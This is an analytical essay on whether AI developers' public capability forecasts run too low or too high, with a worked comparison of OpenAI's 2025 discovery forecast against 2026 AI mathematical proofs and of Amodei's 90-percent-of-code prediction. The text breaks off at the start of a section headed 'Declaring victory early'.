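# Do AI developers' public forecasts understate the capabilities they later release?

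## What counts as a forecast, and how to tell whether it was too low

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) often tell the public what their systems will soon be able to do. Legislators, investors and employers plan around those statements, so it matters whether the statements tend to be too low or too high. Some observers think the companies understate what is coming, and others think they mostly exaggerate it. Still others think the direction of the error depends on the kind of statement.

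A developer forecast is a public statement by an AI company or its leaders about what its own AI, or AI in general, will be able to do by a stated or implied date. The leading developers are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models), Anthropic (Claude) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). Some of their forecasts are dated targets, such as OpenAI's aim of an automated "research intern" by September 2026. Others are remarks by executives. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months. In policy papers for governments, Anthropic has described "powerful AI", its term for AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Safety documents include threshold warnings that a coming model may reach a named level of dangerous capability. Developers also release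 teasers shortly before a launch, usually without numbers.

Outsiders forecast the same things in other ways. Survey panels publish the median of their members' answers. Forecasting platforms pool many people's judgments. Metaculus collects probabilities and scores them, and Manifold runs markets in play money. On Polymarket and Kalshi, people bet real money, and the price of a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens works as a probability. Some of the people on these panels and platforms are superforecasters, who have been unusually accurate in forecasting tournaments. Analysts extend trend lines through past results. There are also leaks from inside the companies, and posts by practitioners who have tried a model early or think they can tell what the next one will be like.

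### Signed error and the log score

Suppose a company forecasts in January that by December its best model will score 60 percent on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. In December its best model scores 75 percent. The signed error is the outcome minus the forecast, 75 − 60 = +15 points, and the plus sign means the forecast was too low. A December score of 50 percent would have given an error of −10 points.

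For dates, subtract the arrival date from the forecast date, so that a positive error still means the forecast was too low. Suppose the same company expected to reach 75 percent in September of next year but got there this December. The error is +9 months, whereas outcome minus forecast would give -9 months even though the company underrated its model. If scores on this benchmark rise by 20 points a year, 15 points is nine months of progress, so the 15-point and nine-month errors are the same error in different units.

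A developer lowballs when it repeatedly forecasts less than it later releases, so a single error of +15 is not enough to count. The term does not imply intent unless someone shows that the low forecasts were deliberate.

Many forecasts give the probability of a yes-or-no event. The usual way to score them is the log score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. Suppose two forecasters are asked whether a company will release a model with a certain skill by June, and the first answers 80 percent and the second 40 percent. If the company releases the model, their base-2 scores are log₂ 0.8 = −0.32 and log₂ 0.4 = −1.32. The first forecaster scores exactly one bit higher because they gave the release twice the probability. If the company does not release it, the two forecasters gave that outcome 20 and 60 percent, so their scores are −2.32 and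 −0.74, and the second scores about 1.6 bits higher. Scores can be added across many questions, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

The log score doesn't show whether forecasts were too low or too high, though. A forecaster who gives 10 percent to things that happen gets the same score as one who gives 90 percent to things that don't. We can use the score to rank developers against outsiders, but to show that developers' forecasts were too low, we also need the direction of their errors.

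### One sentence, four readings

The wording of a forecast often determines, before the outcome is known, whether it will be judged too low. For example, if an executive tells a conference, "We're looking at 60 percent on this benchmark by December," the audience could interpret the statement in four ways.

| Reading | What the speaker means | If the score is 75 | If the score is 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
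| Floor statement | At least 60, almost certainly | Right; no error to measure | Wrong |
| Median forecast | Above 60 and below 60 are equally likely | Too low by 15 | Too high by 10 |
| Goal | The team is working towards 60 | Reached; the team's real expectation stays unknown | Missed |
| "Could" | 60 is possible | Not contradicted | Not contradicted |

The most common mistake is to score floors as medians. Suppose a careful company makes ten unrelated floor statements and is 90 percent sure of each. On average, outcomes will beat nine of them. A critic who reads the ten as medians expects outcomes to beat only about five, and calculates that the chance of beating nine or more is about 1 percent. The critic then wrongly concludes that the company lowballed its forecasts, even though its confidence was exactly right. Floors can still do harm, because a public that hears nothing else will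 form low expectations. In that case, a critic can fairly complain that the company told people little, and can test this by measuring how far the floor lay below what well-informed outsiders expected on the same day.

For comparison, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) includes a properly stated median forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at the nonprofit evaluator METR, predicted the length of software task that the best model would complete half the time by the end of the year. Anyone can score her forecast, because it gave a median of 24 hours, a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th of about 40.

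Forecasts that use "could" or "may" are much harder to check. In a securities filing of early November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for dramatic acceleration. Roughly, a developer meets that threshold when overall progress in capabilities runs at twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to AI research, and automation of that research is a plausible cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argued that Anthropic had already crossed it. She relied on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but she took no part in that assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. If she is right, Anthropic's wording understated how much progress had already accelerated, yet no later event could have proved that wording false.

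### Two yardsticks: the time horizon and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Scores on single benchmarks are awkward for long comparisons, because models run out of problems to fail. Two broader measures have become common. The first is METR's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and for most tasks takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length t. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve for the probability of success,

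p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)),

where a and b are the two numbers that the fit supplies. The time horizon is the t at which p is one half, which is where log t = a/b. METR also publishes a stricter figure for 80 percent success.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people; agents usually finish them several times faster. A model with that horizon can't safely be trusted with every two-hour job. METR's example is GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time. Horizons also vary by domain. In a January note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times lower than for software.

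Measured time horizons are also imprecise. METR gave Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. In May 2026 METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on its task suite at the time. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), carried the uncertainty in the human task times through the calculation. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every variant, while a plausible systematic error in the human times shifted individual horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. Forecasts of the growth rate can therefore be scored fairly strictly, but if a forecast of one model's horizon is off by a factor of two, measurement error may explain the entire gap.

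Equal multiples of task length can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted data on 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty barely rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. The tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so a developer who failed to forecast the first made a smaller mistake than one who failed to forecast the second.

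The other yardstick is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one scale. Because many models have scores on several of the same benchmarks, the research group Epoch AI can estimate how hard each benchmark is, and a model rises by doing well on the hard ones. Epoch arbitrarily set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon. Lee reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164, with the order reversed on software benchmarks alone. Epoch refits the whole statistical model as data arrive, so an old score can change after someone has based a forecast on it.

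### What a model can do, what a company releases, what users get done

Both yardsticks measure performance on tests, which is separate from a company's decision to release a model and from the work people get out of it. Suppose a developer says that by June AI will find serious security flaws as well as an expert. Its best internal model does so in March, the company releases that model in September, and ordinary customers find flaws with it the year after. The forecast was three months too cautious about capability, three months too bold about release, and bolder still about use. A held-back model is one that a developer has trained and uses but has released to nobody or only to selected users. Holding a model back widens the gap between capability and release, and outsiders may not learn the March date for a long time.

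Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly separate the existence of a capability from its deployment and from its effect on society in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organization RAND. They point out that a researcher who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can both be correct. Language models drafted most of the report's text, and the human researchers checked it.

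In late 2026, there was still a wide gap between how models did on tests and how they did at real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees, not even the two at the top of Epoch's index. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. The METR update covered in that article, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks to the suite.

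The writer Ramez Naam (2026) calculated in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that, at 80 percent success, horizons inferred from index scores were 33 times those OpenAI recorded in internal use and 41 times those Google recorded. Some of that difference may come from converting one measure into another, and the companies' internal tasks are not the same as METR's. Even so, a developer whose forecast was accurate for the benchmark could have been far too optimistic about real work.

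### How a track record misleads

The list of forecasts should be fixed before the outcomes are known, because selecting only a company's lowest or highest forecasts afterwards can make it look timid or boastful. The AI Digest, a group that explains AI trends, did this with a survey of 421 people on what would happen in 2025. Epoch AI later reviewed every question, including those people had forecast well. Some forecasts had been too high and others too low.

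Long-range forecasts that were too low can be identified sooner than those that were too high. If a capability forecast for 2030 arrives in 2026, the forecast is already known to be too low, but if it is going to arrive in 2035, nobody can mark the forecast as too high until 2030 has passed. Forecasts that were too low are therefore overrepresented among those settled at any given moment. The same bias can occur within a single year. In early March, after METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, Cotra withdrew her 24-hour median as much too conservative. Had she guessed too high, she would have had to wait until December to be sure.

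Vague claims cause the opposite problem, because they are never counted as misses. "Transformative" and "a big step" could describe almost any model. Sarma and colleagues note that most past predictions about AI timelines were informal, with fuzzy targets and no systematic tracking.

Whether a forecast was too low can also depend on who runs the evaluation. OpenAI reported that its o3 model solved about 25 percent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but the best score in Epoch AI's own runs was about 18.7 percent. A forecast of 22 percent is 3 points too low by OpenAI's figure and 3.3 points too high by Epoch AI's. OpenAI had also paid for the benchmark's development and had access to most of the problems and solutions, according to Sarma and colleagues, and the contributing mathematicians learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced o3's results. Outside evaluations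 also have limits. When METR assessed Anthropic, it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

Benchmarks change, and some become less useful as scores near the maximum. The maintainers of OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, altered most of its tasks in July 2025, so a forecast made that January and a score from that December refer to partly different tests. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its list of tracked risks in April 2025, so a survey question about that risk level could no longer be answered. A forecast of 95 percent can be too low by at most 5 points but too high by as many as 95. Late forecasts on a test where scores are already near the maximum will therefore look optimistic almost regardless of what the forecaster believed.

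Finally, many forecasts can be wrong for the same reason. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, the best FrontierMath score jumped from 2 percent to about 25 percent. Epoch AI found that in the AI Digest survey, the median forecast from before the announcement was about 30 percent below the eventual result, while the median from after it was about 10 percent above. Forty forecasts that all failed to foresee o3 are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about bias than to forty. The same is true when a developer's executives repeat one mistaken expectation in a dozen interviews.

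## The case that developers understate what is coming

On November 6, 2025, OpenAI published a forecast of what AI would discover, and its own models went far past it within a year. The two-sentence forecast appeared in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), an essay on where AI is heading and what governments should do about it. OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026, and was "pretty confident" that it would have systems capable of "more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond". It based the forecast on what its own research progress "appears to indicate", and added that "we could of course be wrong".

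The rest of the essay was less cautious. OpenAI wrote that AI seemed closer to 80 percent of the way to an AI researcher than to 20 percent, and that it expected systems "soon" that could do tasks that take a person days or weeks. It also said it did not know how to think about systems that could do tasks that would take a person centuries. None of these remarks has a date, so a critic can score only the cautious part of the essay, which biases the result towards understatement.

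### What AI proved in 2026

For the first few months of 2026, the forecast looked about right. OpenAI presented a physics preprint that a group of academics and OpenAI staff had produced with help from GPT-5.2. It showed that one class of scattering amplitudes for gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is not zero. Physicists use these amplitudes to compute the probability that particles interact in a particular way. Few people other than specialists would notice the result, which roughly fits the forecast's "very small". In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented an internal model's attempts at ten research-level mathematics problems. The experts who set the problems already had solutions, so even a perfect score would not have settled an open question.

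The next result was harder to call very small. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among a given number of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. For nearly 80 years mathematicians assumed that square grids were the best arrangement. OpenAI announced on May 20, 2026 that an internal general-purpose model had disproved this assumption, according to PixelMind AI's *OpenAI's Reasoning Model Disproves an 80-Year-Old Erdős Conjecture Using Number Theory*. The mathematician Noga Alon called the solution "an outstanding achievement" in comments that OpenAI published. He thought it fair to say that everyone working in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem.

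In August OpenAI announced results on ten more open problems, this time from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI's estimate that finding all the solutions would have taken roughly $2,000 worth of computation at the prices it charged for its Sol model.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), dated September 8, then presented a proof by an internal system on one of the seven problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The system proved that a fluid starting at rest, with only a smooth force acting on it, can reach unlimited speed in a finite time. Whether smooth flow could break down had been an open question for about 90 years. OpenAI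 published the proof with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

The results of October to December were of the same order:

- Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Yang and Mills wrote down this type of theory in 1954, as the physics blogger 4gravitons (2026), in *Yang-Mills Exists*, recounts, and physicists used it for decades without a proof that it makes sense as mathematics. On October 26 OpenAI proved that the pure theory, with no matter in it, exists in four dimensions. The prize problem also asks for a "mass gap", a minimum energy for anything above empty space, and that half is still open.
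- The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, limits how far the number of primes below a given size can stray from a simple estimate. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, puts the proof at more than 250,000 pages, with millions of lines of Lean code behind it.
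- Any linear transformation of ordinary three-dimensional space maps some line through the origin into itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether something similar always holds in a certain kind of infinite-dimensional space. On December 2 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, with a transformation for which it fails.
- The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture held that any four-dimensional space that one can bend continuously into a sphere can also be turned into one smoothly, with no creases. OpenAI disproved it by constructing a space for which only the first is possible. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) describes six papers dated December 4 and a Lean proof of the central theorem.

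On the same day as the Yang–Mills result, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis says that the time needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size, and computer scientists had used it to argue that many other problems are hard too.

The table shows how long before January 1, 2028, the earliest date that fits OpenAI's wording, each of the main results arrived.

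| Result | Developer | Date in 2026 | Months before 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit-distance problem | OpenAI | May 20 | 19 |
| Navier–Stokes | OpenAI | September 8 | 16 |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory | OpenAI | October 26 | 14 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic | November 20 | 13 |
| Invariant subspace problem | Anthropic | December 2 | 13 |
| Smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture | OpenAI | December 4 | 13 |

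OpenAI's essay implied that the first "more significant" discovery would come at least 26 months after the essay was published. If the Erdős problem counts, the discovery came after six months, and the forecast was at least 19 months too late. If only a Millennium Prize Problem counts, it came after ten months, and the forecast was at least 16 months too late.

The later results make it very hard to dismiss the first ones as luck, but they don't count as extra errors, since anyone who failed to foresee Navier–Stokes was likely to miss the rest too. The score also doesn't depend on Anthropic's successes, because the sentence about 2028 referred to systems that OpenAI itself would have, and OpenAI's proofs came first.

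### Was "2028 and beyond" a floor?

A defender of OpenAI can answer that the company never forecast an arrival date. People say "pretty confident" when they are giving a minimum. On this reading, OpenAI meant that significant discoveries would very probably be possible by 2028, without ruling out an earlier date.

On rough assumptions, the floor reading cuts the 16-month error to somewhere between three and seven months. Suppose "pretty confident" meant 85 percent sure by the start of 2028, which was 26 months away. If OpenAI's uncertainty was wide and its median was only half as far off, the median would have been 13 months away, in early December 2026. Navier–Stokes came three months before that, which is an ordinary forecasting error. If OpenAI was less uncertain and the 85 percent date was one and a half times as far off as the median, the median would fall in April 2027 and the error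 would be seven months. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which assumptions are right.

Journalists did not all report the same forecast. The Decoder's *OpenAI says your routine work is too mundane for you to notice* reported that OpenAI expected more significant breakthroughs "by 2028". A discovery in 2026 fits that wording, because "by" makes 2028 a deadline. But a university or research funder that read either version would have had no reason to prepare for one in the autumn of 2026.

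OpenAI's forecast for 2026 is harder to defend as a floor. It wrote that it "expected" very small discoveries that year. This too was literally correct, since a system that can settle a Millennium Prize Problem can presumably also make very small discoveries. But nobody who gave AI about an even chance of solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics by the end of the year would call the discoveries they expected "very small". The 2026 forecast is a better guide to what OpenAI expected than the 2028 one, and it was much too low.

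OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a bolder forecast. He wrote in his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity* that 2026 would likely bring systems that can figure out "novel insights", without the qualifier "very small" that the company's paper used in November. The autumn's proofs fit his forecast, but so would a minor lemma, because Altman didn't say how large the insights would be. The essay is a good reply to the charge that OpenAI told the public nothing, and a critic who cites only the November paper has picked the lower of two forecasts. However, the paper was later, appeared under the company's name, and was the only one to grade the discoveries by size, so a reader who wanted OpenAI's considered view would have relied on it.

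### Mathematics is unusually easy to check

All six results in the table are in mathematics, a likely place for AI to succeed first because software can check proofs without waiting for laboratory experiments. A developer can have a model attempt a proof thousands of times, use a program such as Lean to reject the failures, and train the next model on the proofs that pass.

Even so, a computer can't do all of the checking. OpenAI took its Yang–Mills proof to a committee of five experts, whose findings appear in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026). The committee explained that a computer settles whether a formal proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the theorem is the one that the company announced. OpenAI's formal statement was at first slightly too weak to show that the theory it had constructed was Yang–Mills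 theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

Checking takes much longer in biology. OpenAI, working with PerturbAI and Scripps Research, had thousands of agents analyze existing data from millions of mouse brain cells in 32 minutes, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Science Blog to Showcase AI-Driven Discoveries* (2026). The agents proposed biological mechanisms that scientists now have to test. Nobody will know whether any of them is an important discovery until the experiments are done.

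OpenAI predicted that AI would discover "new knowledge" but did not mention mathematics in the forecast. Elsewhere in the essay, it named materials science, drug development and climate modeling as fields that AI would speed up. If OpenAI had discoveries in those fields in mind, 2028 may still prove about right, or even too early. The fairest assessment is that the forecast greatly underestimated progress in mathematics, while it is too soon to judge it for those fields.

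However, OpenAI already knew in November 2025 that proofs are easy to check, so that doesn't excuse the error in mathematics. Four months earlier, it had also seen its own experimental model reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. A forecaster with that information could have singled out mathematics as the field where large discoveries would come early.

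Some of the problems were also closer to a solution than their age suggests. Quanta Magazine traces the Navier–Stokes result back to work from 2013 on the Euler equations, which describe a fluid with no viscosity. That work indicated that the equations break down in a cylinder whose top and bottom halves spin in opposite directions, and later papers led mathematicians to suspect the same of Navier–Stokes. One of the two proofs in OpenAI's papers on the Poincaré conjecture follows a program that Kim Morrison helped to develop, as Morrison (2026) explains in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* This human groundwork makes the results a smaller leap for AI than "open for 90 years" implies, and it was already public in 2025, so a forecaster could have taken it into account.

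### Two earlier cautions from OpenAI

If developers tend to understate what they will release, there should be examples other than the November 2025 forecast. People who hold this view often cite two, but both are weaker evidence.

In January 2023, two months before OpenAI released GPT-4, an interviewer from the newsletter StrictlyVC asked Altman about the rumors surrounding the model. Altman replied that people were "begging to be disappointed" and that they would be. GPT-4 came out on March 14, and few of its users seemed disappointed. It scored around the top tenth of test-takers on a simulated bar exam, where its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. Altman's remark sounds like an understatement in hindsight, but it is weak evidence about how OpenAI forecasts capabilities, because he was predicting the public's mood, wrongly, and gave no estimate of what the model could do.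 He was also answering people who expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans at nearly everything, and GPT-4 was not that.

The other example is from July 19, 2025, when OpenAI announced that its model had solved five of the six Olympiad problems. Altman and the researcher Alexander Wei both said the company did not plan to release anything with that level of mathematical ability for months. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August, was a different model, as they had said it would be. In late November, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of a model that it reported to be at gold-medal level on the same problems, so anyone with enough computing power could run it four months after OpenAI's announcement.

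OpenAI accurately described its own release plans and told the public about the capability long before selling it, which is the opposite of understating it. But readers could easily have taken "We will not release this for months" to mean that the public would not have the capability for months, when OpenAI could speak only for its own releases and not for other developers'.

### How soon rivals would match Mythos

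Developers also make forecasts about one another. In April 2026, Anthropic estimated that rivals would match the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, a model it was keeping from general release, in 6 to 18 months, or between October 2026 and October 2027. This range is easier to score than a forecast that gives only a minimum. Even the low end would be three months too long if a rival matched the model's hacking ability in July 2026, but the estimate would be correct if the first match came in January 2027.

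It is hard to date when a rival matches Anthropic's model. Both models have to attempt the same hacking tasks with the same tools and budget, preferably in a test run by an outsider. A rival's release date can be misleading. If a rival trained a comparable model in June 2026 and released it in September, the fast end of Anthropic's estimate, October 2026, would be one month too slow judged by the release but four months too slow judged by the capability. Such delays always make the match appear later than it was, so an estimate that was too slow looks more accurate than it was. Anthropic's estimate supports the case for understatement only if a like-for-like comparison shows that a rival caught up before October 2026.

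### Models that the public cannot use

The same gap between having a model and releasing it affects nearly every forecast of 2026, because held-back models produced so many of the year's results. OpenAI used internal models for the Erdős problem in May and the ten problems in August. It described the one that solved Navier–Stokes as "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra". Anthropic had a held-back model called "Model 2" in August. OpenAI offered GPT-5.6 only to selected users in a limited preview. On November 24 Axios reported that both companies had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. According to Axios, many employees no longer believed that the strongest of these could be released safely, and staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

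When a company holds back a model, its public statements can lag behind what it knows even if its forecasts prove accurate. Suppose that in January a company's best public model scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, its best internal model scores 166, and public scores have been rising by a point a month. The company forecasts that it will reach 166 by July, then releases the internal model that month. The signed error is zero, so the forecast looks excellent. But the company already had the capability when it made the forecast, six months before the public learned of it.

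Holding models back can also make a forecast look too high when it was too low. Say the company forecasts in January that AI will reach 175 by December. Its internal model reaches 178 in December, but the company judges it too dangerous to release, and the best model that outsiders can test scores 171. Critics conclude that AI fell 4 points short of the forecast and call it hype, when the internal model in fact beat the forecast by 3. If companies come to release fewer of their best models, as some of the employees in the Axios report want, this mistake will become common, and forecasts judged against released models will look increasingly exaggerated whether or not they are.

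Developers can tell the public about a model before they release it. OpenAI began training the Navier–Stokes model on August 28 and announced the proof only 11 days later, while training was still under way. It said it wanted to inform the world about the pace of progress and "what to expect from upcoming models". But the company gave no figures for the model and said only that it had shown "unprecedented performance" on internal benchmarks. Outsiders could tell from this one proof that a much better model existed, but they had little idea how it would do at anything else.

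### Honest surprise and deliberate understatement

OpenAI's November 2025 forecast was too low for mathematics, but most of the evidence suggests that the company believed it.

OpenAI started training the model that solved Navier–Stokes nearly ten months after it published the forecast, so nobody could have tested that model beforehand and hidden the result. Staff might have guessed from earlier models what was coming, but such a guess is also a forecast and can be honestly wrong.

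OpenAI's account of the proof also suggests that the company did not know what its model could do. On September 1, 2026, it heard a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. The rumor and the new model's benchmark results prompted it to try the model on every open one. It also assigned agents to some "easier" problems, including a question about whether the Euler equations can break down. Nearly 100 agents settled that question in about 50 hours, which, the company wrote, "surprised us". OpenAI moved agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes only after that result. The group that solved Navier–Stokes had about 10,000 agents running at once and finished on September 5, 88 hours after the whole effort began.

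A company that had privately expected to solve Navier–Stokes would have put its agents on it from the beginning. Alpöge, at Anthropic, described a similar reaction to the work on the Riemann hypothesis, writing that what happened along the way "so amazed me". The rumor about Alpöge and the New York University mathematician Tristan Buckmaster was exaggerated. They had solved a version of the Euler problem, not a Millennium Prize Problem.

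This suggests that developers can understate a model's capabilities without hiding anything. How well a model does on very hard problems depends on how much computation someone is willing to use. OpenAI's agents sent 4.9 million messages and wrote about 300 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, across all the problems the company tried that week. Few companies run attempts on that scale without some reason to expect success. Until someone does, the developer may know no more than anyone else about what the model can do, and it will base its forecasts on the smaller tests it has already run.

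OpenAI's other statements fit poorly with a policy of understating what is coming. When the company released GPT-5.5, after the November forecast and before the autumn's proofs, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that recent progress had been "surprisingly slow". He also told them to expect "extremely significant improvements in the medium term", The Decoder reported. That prediction is too vague to score, but it clearly encourages high expectations.

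Showing deliberate understatement would require evidence of what a developer believed when it made its public forecast. An internal forecast that predicted the same event sooner would be strong evidence. So would test results that already showed an ability when an executive described it as a year away, or drafts in which someone changed a predicted date to a later one before publication. A company giving investors or chip suppliers a faster timetable than it gave legislators in the same month would also suggest deliberate understatement.

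Even without such documents, the pattern of errors over time can help distinguish deliberate understatement from honest surprise. Honest errors should shrink as a launch approaches, because staff can try the model. If a developer's statements in the last weeks before launch, when the model is finished and tested, still fall as far below the outcome as its earlier ones, surprise is no longer a plausible explanation. Evidence of intent should therefore come from statements companies make when they already have the model, rather than from forecasts made two years ahead, like OpenAI's.

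Anthropic's November securities filing is a better place to look for understatement. The company wrote that it "may imminently meet" a threshold that Cotra thinks it had already crossed. Unlike OpenAI in 2025, Anthropic was describing its current situation and had its own measurements. But applying the threshold requires judging whether automated research caused the acceleration, and people can disagree about that in good faith. Lawyers also tend to prefer "may" in a securities filing. Anthropic's internal estimates from October would show whether its staff thought they had crossed the threshold before the filing.

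## The case that developers overstate what is coming

Anthropic's filing may have understated how fast its research was moving, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also made the best-known AI forecast that turned out too high. On March 10, 2025, an interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, asked him what AI would do to jobs, and he took programming as his example. He thought AI would be writing 90 percent of the code in "three to six months", and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it. In the transcript, the Council's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025), he qualified this by saying that programmers would still have to decide what an app was for, how it fitted with other people's code and whether its design was secure, so he expected AI to make them more productive for a while.

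The forecast ran out on September 10, 2025. Whether it had come true depended on whose code he meant, which he hadn't said.

### Ninety percent of whose code?

That September, The Information took him to mean all code everywhere. Its reporters asked Anthropic's Claude about the forecast, and Claude gave it an F. Citing industry surveys, Claude estimated that AI generated about 40 percent of all code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is weak evidence, but the true share of production code would have to be about four times Claude's estimate for the forecast to be correct on this reading.

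Amodei defended a narrower version of the prediction that AI would write 90 percent of code. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that it was "absolutely true" "within Anthropic and within a number of companies that we work with". When Benioff asked whether the model was really writing 90 percent of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said this was true of "many teams", but "not uniformly". That qualification got less attention than the claim. *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, is typical of the coverage.

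Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, checked the claim that month using Amodei's public remarks and private conversations with Anthropic employees. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he concluded that AI was writing about half of the lines that Anthropic merged into shared codebases. A minority of teams had reached 90 percent. With single-use scripts included, AI's share across the company was probably closer to 90 percent than to 50, but Greenblatt doubted that listeners had understood Amodei to be counting those scripts.

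Figures Anthropic later published imply that Claude's share of the company's merged code passed 90 percent between 14 and 18 months after the forecast, which is 8 to 12 months after the last date Amodei had allowed. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of that code before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding tool, Claude Code. The share was above 80 percent by May 2026, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company put it above 90 percent for September 2026 in the prospectus for its share sale, as reported in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026).

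The May figure could be a little low. Anthropic can't trace every line that Claude wrote, and the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude include some that other software generated. If, for example, Claude wrote 81 of 100 merged lines, other programs generated 10 and people typed 9, Claude's share of the total would be 81 percent, but its share of the lines written by either Claude or a person would be 90 percent.

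The volume of code gives another estimate of when Claude's share of the code reached 90 percent. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If engineers were still typing as much by hand as they had in 2024, Claude's share was 7/8, or about 88 percent, and it would reach 90 percent once output hit ten times the 2024 level. In the third quarter, the average was more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two multiples may not be fully comparable, because a few engineers running many agents can raise an average far above what is typical. Still, they point to the same few months, unless engineers had largely stopped typing code, in which case Claude's share reached 90 percent earlier in the year.

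| What counts as "the code" | AI's share in autumn 2025 | When it passed 90 percent | Months after the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All code, everywhere | 20–25 percent of production code, by Claude's estimate | Nobody has measured it | Unknown |
| Code merged at Anthropic | About 50 percent | Between May and September 2026 | 8–12 |
| Anything useful written at Anthropic, including throwaway scripts | Nearer 90 than 50 percent | By January 2026, if the company's leaders were counting this way | 0–4 |

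At least one skeptic now thinks the forecast may have been right, if it is read as a claim about all code. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a post on a long-running technology blog, marked the forecast's first anniversary. The blogger had saved the quotation a year earlier, expecting to laugh at it, but now guessed that AI might well be generating 90 percent or more of new lines. The post also explains well why that number is less impressive than it sounds. People may be writing about as much code as before, while AI adds services and apps that nobody would otherwise have written. If AI writes ten lines for every line that people write, its share is 10/11, or 91 percent, even if it has not replaced a single human line.

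### Declaring victory early

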